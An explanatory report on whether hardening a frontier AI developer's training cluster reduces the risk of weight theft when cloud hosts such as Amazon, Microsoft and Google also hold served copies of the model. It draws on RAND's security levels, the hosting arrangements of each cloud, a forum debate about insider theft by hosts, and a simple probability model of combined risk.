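# Does securing a training cluster matter when the model is also served through Amazon, Microsoft and Google?

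## Background: weights, training clusters and security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, train them in large data centres full of specialised chips. They sell access to the finished models through their own services and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose data centres hold further copies of the weights. If a thief can copy the weights from a less secure data centre, it is unclear how much heavy security at the training site helps.

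### What a thief has to take

A language model works by doing a long sequence of multiplications and additions. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies those numbers by its weights, layer after layer, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Engineers choose the architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of the layers, before training starts. Training then sets the values of the weights.

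Training a model's weights is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. A thief who takes the weights avoids that cost, along with the data collection and research behind the training. The thief then needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which an engineer could memorize and the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights. Neither is much of an obstacle to someone who can rent a few racks of AI chips.

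The developer also loses control of how people use the model. It can refuse or log a paying customer's requests, or close the account, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy. In *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) adds that a thief can remove the safety fine-tuning, the extra training that makes a model decline dangerous requests. No one can recall a leaked copy. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

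The size of a model's weights makes them harder to steal. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, and frontier models had reached terabytes by 2024. Weights are also a single digital object, so a security team knows what it is guarding. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation.

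RAND suggests one defence that relies on large models taking a long time to extract when output is limited. Approved researchers could run any code against the weights, but each could take out no more than one gigabyte of results a month, with perhaps fifty such accounts in all. An attacker who controlled all fifty would need 20 months to extract a one-terabyte model. However, an attacker could need less time, because a copy that keeps only half a byte per weight still performs decently, and for some architectures a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises planning as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, which reduces the 20 months to two.

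These limits work because almost everything that legitimately leaves the machine is small. They do not affect a full copy of the weights that the developer itself sends to another company's data centre.

### Why a running model exposes its weights

During training, thousands of chips work through the data and exchange corrections, which constantly change the weights. Inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, only reads them. The two jobs use similar equipment. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes data centres that do both on accelerators, which are chips built for this kind of arithmetic, with fast memory that caches the model's parameters. Working copies of a model's weights therefore sit in the memory of the machines that serve it for as long as it is on sale.

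Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a processor needs their true values to run the model, and ordinary encryption hides those values. Cryptographers have methods for computing on encrypted numbers, but they require too much computation for models of this size. The hardware that runs the model therefore has to decrypt the weights before it can produce the first word of an answer.

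The experts in RAND's study most strongly favoured confidential computing as a remedy. The processor isolates a region of memory that the machine's operator should be unable to read. The key to the weights stays inside that region, where audited code decrypts them, runs the model and releases only the response. The weights are still readable inside the region while in use, so their protection depends on how well the processor isolates it.

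### Clusters, clouds and marketplaces

A dedicated cluster is a data centre, or a separate part of one, that a single AI developer uses, mainly for training. This helps security because the rules on who enters, which software runs and what the network carries can be set for one organisation's needs across the whole site. Training also does not involve handling requests from the public, so the developer can cut most outside connections if it accepts the inconvenience.

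Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, which in this report means Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They rent out computing to a vast number of customers from data centres grouped into named regions, and their own staff look after the buildings and machines. They also build and run dedicated clusters for AI developers, so the same company sometimes runs both a training cluster and a public cloud.

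A model marketplace is a cloud service that sells access to many developers' models. Amazon has Bedrock, Microsoft has the Azure model catalogue (now part of Microsoft Foundry) and Google has Vertex AI. For example, a bank that already keeps its data with Amazon can send requests to a model there under the same contract and access rules as the rest of its computing. The bank receives the model's answers but not its weights. Machines in the cloud company's data centres must hold the weights, often in several regions at once, and who operates those machines varies between arrangements.

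### Five attackers and five levels

Most of the vocabulary used in this debate comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of gaining access to weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software to bribery to military takeover. Two of them are particularly relevant here. One is the existence of additional, less secure copies. Attackers found backups of Uber's user data, for example, in a less protected environment. The other is a vendor with access to sensitive information, as when hackers used a subcontractor's credential to enter the US Office of Personnel Management.

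The report then sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. The table gives one requirement per level out of dozens. The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of one operation | One requirement |
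|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encrypt the weights in storage and on untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Keep the weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Let authorised staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
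| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Cap in hardware the total data that can leave, for example at 5% of the weights' size per year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Keep every copy on an isolated network or inside sealed hardware that cannot output the weights |

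The security levels describe how likely a system is to stop an attack. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, but the most capable states can mount more than a hundred of those a year. RAND also scores the feasibility of each attack for a single attempt, so the chance that someone eventually succeeds is higher.

RAND's requirements allow a standard cloud provider's data centres at SL1 and SL2. At SL3, they call for a cloud network reserved for sensitive data (RAND's example is Amazon's separate government cloud), machines that no other organisation shares, and no access to the weights for any third-party service. For SL4, RAND suspects that standard cloud service will not be enough, though "a more boutique service" might be, and it rules out any cloud arrangement that does not give the developer's hardware at least its own room. The benchmarks leave open the important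 question of whether a hyperscaler that hosts a model counts as a third party in this sense or as part of the developer's own protected setup.

RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and its experts agreed much less about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well below that. That estimate is now more than a year old, and no company had published a figure to check it against.

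### Copies, settings and the internet

RAND asks the developer to know where every copy of the weights is and to hold each one to the same requirements, but it does not set a maximum number of copies. Every copy matters because a thief can take the weights from a less secure one, however comprehensive the rest of the security is. At SL2, the developer searches its internal network for stray copies or prevents them. At SL3, the weights are stored in a small number of centrally managed locations, and no more than 20 people can make a copy. Each new full copy also needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

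Those copies sit in five settings: training, research on trained models, internal use by the developer's staff, public access through an API (the interface that lets outside software send requests to the model), and customer premises, where a separate organisation runs the model independently. A marketplace copy does not fit neatly into any of these, because the public reaches it through an API, as in the fourth, but the weights are on another company's machines, as in the fifth.

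High security is difficult to combine with public access, because customers expect the model to be online all the time. The annual SL4 output cap, at five per cent of the model's size, would be 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. At roughly four bytes per token, sending a million users a thousand tokens each per day would use that up in under two weeks. A developer could spread the traffic over many protected setups, each with its own allowance, but this would require more copies of the model. RAND says that the right threshold needs more research.

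RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 as a whole was not yet achievable, and that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard practice. It proposed completely isolating training and much of research from outside networks. For models in production, it proposed a machine-learning version of the hardware security module, a sealed device that uses a secret without revealing it. No machine-learning version existed, but the authorities that vouch for websites' identities already guard their most important keys in roughly this way. A frontier model would need many such devices, closely linked, each holding weights that it could run but never output.

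Two years later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models and says developers can now build them with proven technology. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and the report recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Those uses are very different from an ordinary marketplace open to any business with an account. Thiergart had listed whether inference can continue at all under SL5 as an open problem, and the new design does not clearly solve it for a mass-market service.

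So the copy in the training cluster can, at least in principle, have much stronger protection than the copies in the clouds. That extra protection may add little for weights that an attacker can steal more easily from a cloud. But some weights exist only in the cluster, including half-trained versions, models that the developer keeps for its own use, and finished models awaiting release. A model that goes to three clouds in March may exist only in the cluster in January. Attackers also differ in which copies they can reach, and a criminal gang and a state intelligence service have very different chances of stealing the same copy. The question is therefore for which weights, against which attackers, and for how long securing the training cluster changes the chance of theft.

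## How many places hold a served model, and who runs them

A model sold through a cloud leaves the training cluster as a set of files, which are loaded into the memory of machines in other buildings. The host provides those machines, and the operator runs the inference software on them and decides who can log in. Amazon is both host and operator for the models on Bedrock, whereas Microsoft hosts some copies of Claude that Anthropic operates.

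### From checkpoint to customer request

Training software saves the weights at intervals as checkpoints. After the last round of training and safety testing, the developer picks the checkpoint it will sell. Those weights are still in the cluster's storage, where the developer's training engineers and storage administrators can reach them. If the developer rents the building, some of the landlord's staff may also be able to reach them.

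A checkpoint must be converted before it can be used to serve customers. Engineers remove the numbers that only training uses, often round the weights to fewer bits, and split them into pieces that fit the memory of individual accelerators. They also prepare the calculations for a particular chip. Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs each need different code, so a model sold through several clouds may exist in several packages. The developer's inference engineers do most of this work, sometimes with help from the chip designer's specialists. Conversion doesn't protect the weights, because a thief with a Trainium package could run it on rented Trainium chips or use ordinary engineering to turn it back into a general format.

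The developer then sends the package to the host, normally encrypted, over an outbound route that can carry the whole model. Under RAND's SL4 output cap of 5% of the model's size a year, one full copy would use twenty years of allowance, so a cluster with such a cap needs a separate, closely guarded route for releases. The host's storage systems then hold the encrypted files, and the machines that will run the model need some way to get the key.

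The operator normally keeps a stored copy in each region where it plans to run the model, and cloud storage services usually spread files over several buildings so that a fire in one does not destroy them. When a machine starts serving the model, it fetches the files, obtains the key, decrypts the weights and divides them among its accelerators. Software does all of this without anyone looking at the weights. But people administer that software, the operating system and the machine itself. Experts disagree about whether hardware can prevent all of these people from accessing the weights.

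When demand rises, a scheduling program starts the model on more machines, creating another working copy each time. This is hard to reconcile with RAND's SL3 rule that several people approve each new full copy. A developer could read the rule as covering only stored copies, because accelerator memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Under that reading, the rule doesn't limit the number of working copies, even though each one contains everything a thief needs.

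While the model is being served, the operator's engineers update the inference software and the host's technicians replace failed parts. On Bedrock, both groups answer to Amazon. For the copies of Claude on Azure, the engineers answer to Anthropic and the technicians to Microsoft. A failed accelerator holds no readable data once unplugged, but a local disk that cached the weights still holds them, so the host has to wipe or destroy the disk.

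A cloud host may have to keep serving a model long after its developer has replaced it. *GPT-6 Astra*, the Bedrock documentation page from Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business) for OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, gives 8 September 2027 as the model's earliest end-of-life date, a full year after its launch there. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Amazon therefore has to keep the older model in service for almost ten months after OpenAI replaced it, and a host that carries several generations at once has several sets of weights to guard. End of life only means that customers can no longer call the model. Deleting the files is a separate step, and on Bedrock only AWS can do it.

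### Bedrock's deployment accounts

An account in Amazon's cloud is a container for machines, storage and permissions, and nobody can enter it unless its owner lets them. AWS's *Data protection* describes one "Model Deployment Account" for each model provider in each region where Bedrock is available. Amazon's Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts. After a provider delivers a model, Bedrock copies the provider's software into them, making what AWS calls a deep copy. In programming, a deep copy is a full duplicate rather than a link to the original, so a provider presumably could not withdraw its model by deleting the files it had delivered.

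The model providers have no access to the accounts. AWS presents this as a privacy assurance, since a bank can send confidential documents to Claude on Bedrock without Anthropic seeing them. The rule also applies to checks for misuse. AWS's *Data retention* explains that some developers let Amazon offer a model only if people review suspicious traffic, and that Amazon's staff do this rather than the developer's. For Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which belong to Anthropic's top generally available line, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and that people may review whatever its classifiers flag. Customers in one enterprise programme are exempt until the end of 2026.

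The arrangement that keeps Anthropic from seeing the bank's documents also keeps it from accessing the copy of its own weights on AWS. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can log in to a deployment account to check what software runs beside the model, who signed in last night or how much data left. If an intruder copied the weights from an AWS region in Asia, the developer would depend on AWS to notice and tell it. The developer can ask for audit reports, question AWS's security team or negotiate inspection rights in its contract, but each of these goes through AWS. Amazon may well guard the accounts better than a young AI company could, but the developer has to take much of that on trust.

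AWS says that Bedrock follows a "zero operator access" model, subject to the review just described. The phrase refers to customers' data, such as prompts, and doesn't necessarily cover model weights.

Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic disagree about how many people at the hosts could get at the weights, partly because they count different groups. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), which refers to Anthropic's published safety policy, Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people have access to systems that process Claude's weights, if cloud companies' staff are included. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access, and that he expected fewer people to have it outside the company than inside. Habryka answered that authorisation didn't matter,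 since a data-centre executive can more or less walk up to the machines. Neither gave a headcount from a cloud company. They could both be right, because far more people can physically reach a machine than have permission to read what is on it.

### Cloud services that the developer runs itself

Amazon also sells Claude through a second service. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a service that Anthropic operates, running the models on capacity separate from Bedrock's, while Amazon checks customers' identity and bills them. When the service launched, Anthropic told customers in *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* that their data would leave the AWS boundary. Anthropic now runs inference on AWS infrastructure for workspaces (a customer's separate project areas) created from 18 September 2026, but may still run it elsewhere for older ones.

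Amazon's data centres can therefore hold copies of Claude under two different arrangements. In the deployment accounts, Anthropic sees nothing. In its own service, Anthropic can choose the software, watch the logs and decide which of its engineers may log in, though Amazon's technicians still have physical access to the machines. The second arrangement lets Anthropic detect an attack that comes through the software, but it helps much less against someone who tampers with the hardware.

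Microsoft's cloud also has more than one operator, depending on the model. Microsoft operates inference for the OpenAI models on Azure, as InfoQ (2026) reported in July, so its staff run the machines, not OpenAI's. Anthropic has always operated Claude there. Rajeswari (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, wrote in April that Claude ran on Anthropic-managed infrastructure even when a customer selected a region in Sweden or Germany. Anthropic later added a version that runs on Azure's machines. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported in June that Azure infrastructure handles everything in this version from incoming requests to the GPU computation, while Anthropic remains the seller and operator. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* says the chips are Nvidia GB300s.

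Foundry customers can choose between the two versions only for some models. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* listed eighteen Claude models, of which seven could run on Azure. The other eleven, including Fable 5.2 and the restricted-availability Mythos 5.2, ran only on what Anthropic calls its own infrastructure. A company that buys Fable 5.2 through Foundry gets an Azure web address and an Azure bill, but Microsoft need not host the model. What Anthropic calls its own infrastructure may be in a building that another company owns. Anthropic also describes Claude Platform on AWS as running on Anthropic-managed infrastructure, and much of that is Amazon's hardware.

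Google's cloud serves both Google's own models and third-party ones. Google develops Gemini and runs Vertex AI, so it can sell access to a Gemini model there without the model leaving the company. Copies may still move from a closely guarded training site to ordinary cloud data centres, but Google's own security team can track them throughout. Google has also offered Claude, a third-party model, on Vertex AI as a managed service. Its role there is roughly the same as Amazon's with Bedrock, though it is less clear how closely Anthropic can monitor the machines.

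### What a region list counts

The table sets out the flagship models of late 2026, with one slightly older or smaller model where a cloud runs that instead.

| Model | Sold through | As of | Who operates the machines | Regions listed | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Amazon Bedrock | September 2026 | Amazon | 17 | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Microsoft Foundry | September 2026 | Microsoft | No number; worldwide or US-only | Not stated |
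| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's own API | November 2026 | OpenAI | None | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Platform on AWS | November 2026 | Anthropic, on Amazon's machines for newer workspaces | All commercial regions | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Microsoft Foundry | November 2026 | Anthropic, on its own infrastructure | No number; worldwide only | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Microsoft Foundry | November 2026 | Anthropic, on Microsoft's machines | No number; worldwide or US-only | Nvidia GB300 when the service launched |
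| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google's own API | November 2026 | Google | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The regions column does not reliably show how many places hold the weights, because a listed region may only be a place from which customers can send requests. This weakens an inference Habryka made about Claude. From its availability in a wide variety of Amazon and Google regions, he inferred that the weights had gone to a large number of both companies' data centres, and he extended the point to Microsoft once Claude's arrival on Foundry was public.

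Dickens explains in *Introducing cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock* that when a customer calls the model from a source region, Bedrock passes the request to a destination region with spare computing power. The weights have to be in the destination region, but the source region needs only a network connection. Dickens counts more than 25 AWS regions for GPT-5.6, but that figure is a poor guide to how many hold the model.

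AWS lists GPT-6 Astra in 17 regions, from Ohio to São Paulo and Osaka, but the list proves the presence of the weights in only one, Oregon. That is the only region with an option to keep a request where it started. Twelve regions, all outside North America, offer only worldwide routing, under which Bedrock may process the request anywhere. The other five, four in the United States and one in Canada, can also use a US routing profile. More than one region probably holds the weights, since Amazon offers routing within a country to pool the capacity of several regions, but nothing on the page shows that a machine in Frankfurt has ever held Astra.

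Prices encourage customers to choose worldwide routing, the least strict option. A million input tokens for Astra cost $10 with worldwide routing and $11 with either of the stricter kinds. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) confirms that worldwide routing is cheaper for OpenAI's models generally. If most customers take the discount, Amazon can serve the world from fewer places, which also helps protect the weights.

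Azure's lists need the same caution. Microsoft offered GPT-5.6 in 28 regions from the first day, but through a deployment type that, according to Microsoft's documentation, may process requests in any Azure region with the model. The same is true of Claude on Foundry. InfoQ reported that a deployment in Sweden has a European address, but its computation may happen in the United States.

Laws and customers that require data to stay in one country increase the number of sites to defend, because a provider that promises to process requests only in that country must keep a copy of the weights there. In August 2026 Amazon began to offer GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, two of the cheaper models in that family, with processing only in India. Requests go to regions such as Mumbai and Hyderabad, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026). This list of regions therefore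 shows that at least one copy is in India.

The number of regions listed can also be far lower than the number of copies of the model. A region usually contains several data centres, and each can run the same model on thousands of accelerators. If eight accelerators together hold one working copy, 8,000 accelerators in a single region hold 1,000 copies of the weights.

The number of separately run environments probably matters more to a thief than the number of copies or buildings. A hacker who breaks into the system that manages a thousand copies needs to steal only one, and would face much the same defences if there were ten. Spies trying to bribe a technician or tamper with a hardware delivery gain more from extra buildings, because each building has its own staff and deliveries.

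### Where GPT-6 Astra went

Astra is a useful test because OpenAI rates its cybersecurity capability as Critical, the top level on the company's own scale. It is the first OpenAI model at that level, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted. If any released model stayed off other companies' machines for security reasons, one might expect it to be Astra.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and said that it would reach paying ChatGPT users, OpenAI's own API, Azure and Bedrock over the coming days. Microsoft opened it to customers in a limited-access programme the same day. Amazon made it generally available on 8 September, five days after OpenAI's first release, and runs it on Bedrock's own inference engine, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). OpenAI's frontier models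 were still new to Bedrock, where GPT-5.5 had become generally available only in June, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026).

The limited release at the start did little to protect the weights. A limited-access programme controls who may send requests to a model, but the whole model has to be on the cloud provider's machines to serve even one approved customer. Microsoft's data centres must therefore have held Astra by 3 September, and Amazon's by 8 September. Both probably had it earlier, because engineers have to load and test a model of this size before launch.

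Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other firms' data, may also host Astra. It offered the model in a private preview "within the secure Snowflake perimeter", which could mean that it runs its own copy or that it forwards requests to a cloud that already has one. Customers would see no difference, but only the first arrangement would add another place that holds the weights.

By about the start of December, OpenAI had also announced that eligible AWS customers could use GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding exploitable flaws in software, through OpenAI's Daybreak programme for security work. The bank JPMorgan Chase was already using OpenAI's cyber models on Bedrock to test its own defences. So even for its specialised cyber models, OpenAI relies on Amazon to hold the weights, although it screens the customers who use them.

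It is less clear where the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was served. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's frontier model for the hardest projects, and Mynavi News reported that it went on sale on 17 November through ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's API. In its December announcement with Amazon, OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Cyber as "coming soon" to Bedrock and mentioned Astra without a version number. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been on both clouds by then, or it may have spent some weeks only on machines under OpenAI's control, which would be longer than its predecessor did.

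### Government and customer-premises copies

Amazon keeps separate copies of some OpenAI models in GovCloud, two US regions that are isolated from its commercial cloud and meant for public agencies and regulated industries. GPT-5.4 arrived in one of them on 3 June 2026, and AWS (2026) promised that customers' data would stay inside GovCloud, which requires a copy of the weights there. GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna followed in both regions on 24 August, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Astra's list of 17 regions includes neither GovCloud region. RAND used GovCloud as its example of an SL3 network, yet in September 2026 it held OpenAI's cheaper models while Astra, the model with the Critical rating, ran in the commercial cloud, probably because government approvals take time.

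Some customers want the model in their own building. Since 2025, for example, Google has offered Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs in the customer's data centre and can work without an internet connection. Running offline blocks most remote attackers, but the customer's own technicians have physical access to the machines. The developer also can't monitor these machines as well as those on Bedrock, because a machine with no outside connection cannot send an alert when someone opens its case.

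## The view that the least secure host sets the limit

When several companies hold working copies of the same weights, a thief needs only one of them to have poor security. Habryka argued in November 2025 that this limits what a developer can achieve by securing its own buildings. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, he wrote that an AI company's weight security is "at most as good as its compute providers' security". He published the post on the day Anthropic announced that Claude was coming to Microsoft's cloud as well as Amazon's and Google's. He complained that Anthropic had promised more in its published policy than it could deliver, which Anthropic disputes, but his reasoning applies to any developer that gives its weights to a cloud host.

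### From ordinary data centres to a stolen copy

Because Claude was available on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, Habryka inferred that many of those companies' data centres held its weights. He thought these were ordinary sites without the extra precautions of clouds reserved for government work. He doubted, for example, that Anthropic could watch the machines through cameras or read tamper-proof records of who had touched them. Even with both, he argued, Anthropic would struggle to confirm that the cameras covered the right machines.

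He seems to have been wrong about Microsoft at the time, because Claude on Foundry began as what Anthropic's documentation calls a commercial integration for billing and access. Azure's machines did not run the model until 30 June 2026. Microsoft's data centers could still have held Claude before then, because Anthropic had committed to buying $30 billion of Azure computing capacity under the same partnership, according to a Reuters report that Tech Wire Asia cited. Either way, the argument holds if any one host is weak, and Amazon and Google were already serving the model.

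Habryka then supposes that a senior executive at one of the hosts orders a team to get the weights. With that backing, the team could enter the building and edit the access logs. It could also redirect the traffic that sets up a new copy of the model, so that the copy lands on a machine it chose. The team would need to succeed at only one data centre. An ordinary thief has to get past the host's guards and supervisors, but here they work for the executive who ordered the theft.

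The team still has to get the weights out of a running machine. The weights are readable in memory while the model runs, and Habryka thinks it is extremely difficult to stop someone with unlimited physical access from copying them. His main evidence is Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on how to run a model safely on machines that an attacker may control. Most of its measures were not standard practice in data centres, so he took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's hosts had not yet adopted them. This is indirect evidence, since Anthropic could have negotiated protections that ordinary cloud customers don't get. A commenter on the post objected that Amazon builds its servers so that no employee can reach customers' data. Habryka replied that a mildly sophisticated team with unlimited access to a typical rack could still read the weights.

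If each step of this argument holds, someone inside a host can take the weights no matter how well the developer guards its training cluster. In a postscript, Habryka went further and guessed that many attackers weaker than states could now get Claude's weights, because Microsoft's data centres had a worse reputation for security than Amazon's or Google's. He added that he was really not confident of this. If he was right, adding Microsoft as a host made Claude less secure even though nothing had changed at Amazon, Google or the training cluster.

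By the same reasoning, the limit can differ between models from the same developer. If Microsoft were the least secure host, its weaknesses would matter more for Opus 5.5, which customers can run on Azure's machines, than for Fable 5.2, which Foundry offers only on what Anthropic calls its own infrastructure.

### Would a host steal from its own customer?

Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a corporate espionage team capable of such a theft. He also guessed that there was about a 6% chance that any of the three would decide, within the next year, that trying to steal a competitor's weights was worth the risk. That year ended in November 2026, but the second guess is hard to score because a successful theft might never become public.

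The entrepreneur Max Hodak told Habryka on Twitter that Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain. Habryka agreed that the bet looked poor at the time, but said it would look better if 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best frontier model, stolen weights made having it 10% more likely, and the chance of getting caught was under 10%. If "10% more likely" means 10 percentage points, the theft is worth 3% of the company's value. At a 10% chance of discovery, the theft is profitable on average unless getting caught would destroy more than 30% of that value.

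Hodak replied that executives would not treat a felony as a business calculation, since they could go to prison and the company could face prosecution. He put the chance that Microsoft has a team attacking its own American customers at about zero. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests even though, as far as he could tell, they had much less to gain. The comparison shows that people at large companies sometimes commit serious fraud despite the penalties. But Volkswagen deceived regulators about its own cars, whereas a cloud company would be stealing from a customer, and its business depends on customers trusting it with their data.

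The broader argument doesn't depend on an executive being dishonest. Another participant in the thread noted that criminal groups typically hack an employee and use that person's access. An honest cloud administrator can still lose a password or approve a fraudulent login. Habryka's 6% covers only theft that a host itself decides on, so a complete estimate for a host would have to add theft by outside hackers, bribed technicians and spies.

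Habryka also wasn't sure that better security at Anthropic would be good for the world, and he didn't think the company's use of these hosts was especially reckless. When someone in the thread asked why good security might be harmful, a commenter gave two reasons. Poor security might slow the race between developers, because a company may hesitate to start a $100 billion training run if competitors can steal the result. Outsiders worried about what a secretive lab is building could also use stolen weights to check whether the model threatens them. The commenter called this a terrible way to audit a lab, but doubted that a better one would arrive soon.

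Neither reason is very reassuring. Theft could also speed up the race by giving the leader's model to a company that was behind, and a criminal gang with stolen weights is unlikely to check them for national security risks. Both reasons also concern whether a lower chance of theft is desirable, not how much a secure cluster lowers it.

### Weak chips as well as weak buildings

Elsie Jang, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (2026), reached a similar conclusion by looking at hardware. In her view, a developer's weights are no more secure than "the least secure chip or data center" in use. Anthropic trains and serves its models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and each has its own security design. Jang found from public documents that only Nvidia's GPUs appeared to offer confidential computing on the chip itself. A developer that served its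 model from a single well-guarded building could therefore still have a weak point if it used several kinds of chip there.

A developer could keep its most sensitive weights on the best-protected chips, but Jang expects this to get harder as the hardware becomes more varied. The model may also be served from more locations. Since 2025, American policy has promoted exporting complete AI packages, including chips, data centres and models, to allied countries. Jang expects American cloud companies to run many of these sites, where local employees or the local government may be among the threats. Serving a model from a dozen countries gives attackers more chances to find a poorly monitored copy.

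### Adding up the risk

A simple probability model shows how much each place contributes. Suppose that several separately run environments hold the same weights, and call the chance that someone steals them from a given place within a year *p*. The chance that this place keeps its copy safe for the year is 1 − *p*. If the places fail independently, multiplying these figures gives the chance that all of them stay safe, and the chance of at least one theft is whatever remains:

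P(theft) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The table applies this formula to one training cluster and three equally secure hosts. The input figures are invented because no one has reliable estimates of the real ones.

| Chance of theft at each host | Total with cluster at 5% | Total with cluster at 0.5% | Total with cluster at 0% | Percentage points saved by cutting the cluster from 5% to 0.5% |
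|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.4% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 4.4 |
| 3% | 13.3% | 9.2% | 8.7% | 4.1 |
| 30% | 67.4% | 65.9% | 65.7% | 1.5 |

If each host's risk is 3%, making the cluster ten times safer lowers the total risk from 13.3% to 9.2%, so after heavy spending the developer still has more than two-thirds of the original risk. Even a perfect cluster would leave 8.7%. If each host's risk is 0.5%, the same work removes more than two-thirds of the total risk, lowering it from 6.4% to 2.0%. The difference supports Habryka's view that weak hosts limit what a developer can achieve.

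However, the last column shows that the work prevents almost as many thefts in either case. Cutting the cluster's risk by 4.5 percentage points lowers the overall risk by 4.5 points multiplied by the chance that no host loses the weights. That chance is 91% with each host's risk at 3% and 98.5% with each at 0.5%, so the reduction barely changes. Hardening the cluster becomes nearly useless only if the hosts are very insecure. If each host's risk is 30%, at least one will probably lose the weights within the year anyway.

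Habryka's estimates fit the formula only loosely. His 6% is the chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worthwhile, so the chance of a successful theft should be lower. If half of such attempts worked, the three hosts together would contribute 3%. A cluster with a 5% chance of theft would bring the total to just under 8%, and cutting the cluster's chance to 0.5% would reduce the total to 3.5%. On these figures, cluster security still matters a lot despite the threat of a dishonest host. The hosts would dominate the total only if they were much more exposed to other attackers.

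### Attackers who choose their target

The formula treats each place's risk as fixed, but attackers respond to defences. A group that gives up on a hardened cluster can put the same people and money into attacking a cloud host. If this raised each cloud host's risk from 3% to 4%, hardening the cluster would lower the total only from 13.3% to 12.0%.

An attacker who can afford one serious attempt will pick the place with the best chance of success for the money. If every place costs the same to attack, that attacker's overall chance of success is the highest chance at any single place. With the hosts at 3%, cutting the cluster's figure from 5% to 3% helps, but cutting it further doesn't help until the hosts improve too. Jang's wording fits this case best, and fits less well when several groups attack different places at once, because each group might succeed where the others fail.

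Yearly averages can also mislead. A host's 3% might mean that a very capable attacker tries once in ten years and has a 30% chance of success. Suppose this attacker targets the cluster and all three hosts in the same year, with a 50% chance of success at the cluster before hardening and 5% afterwards. The cluster and each host then have the same average risks as in the table's middle row, but hardening the cluster lowers the total only from 8.3% to 6.7%. This is less than half the reduction in that row, because the attacker will probably steal the weights from at least one host anyway.

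Averaging across attackers can mislead because they vary so much. A criminal gang might fail at every site, while a state agency might have a good chance at each one. An average of the two could make the cluster look like an important barrier even if the gang never reaches it and the agency can easily bypass it through another host.

### When one break-in opens several places

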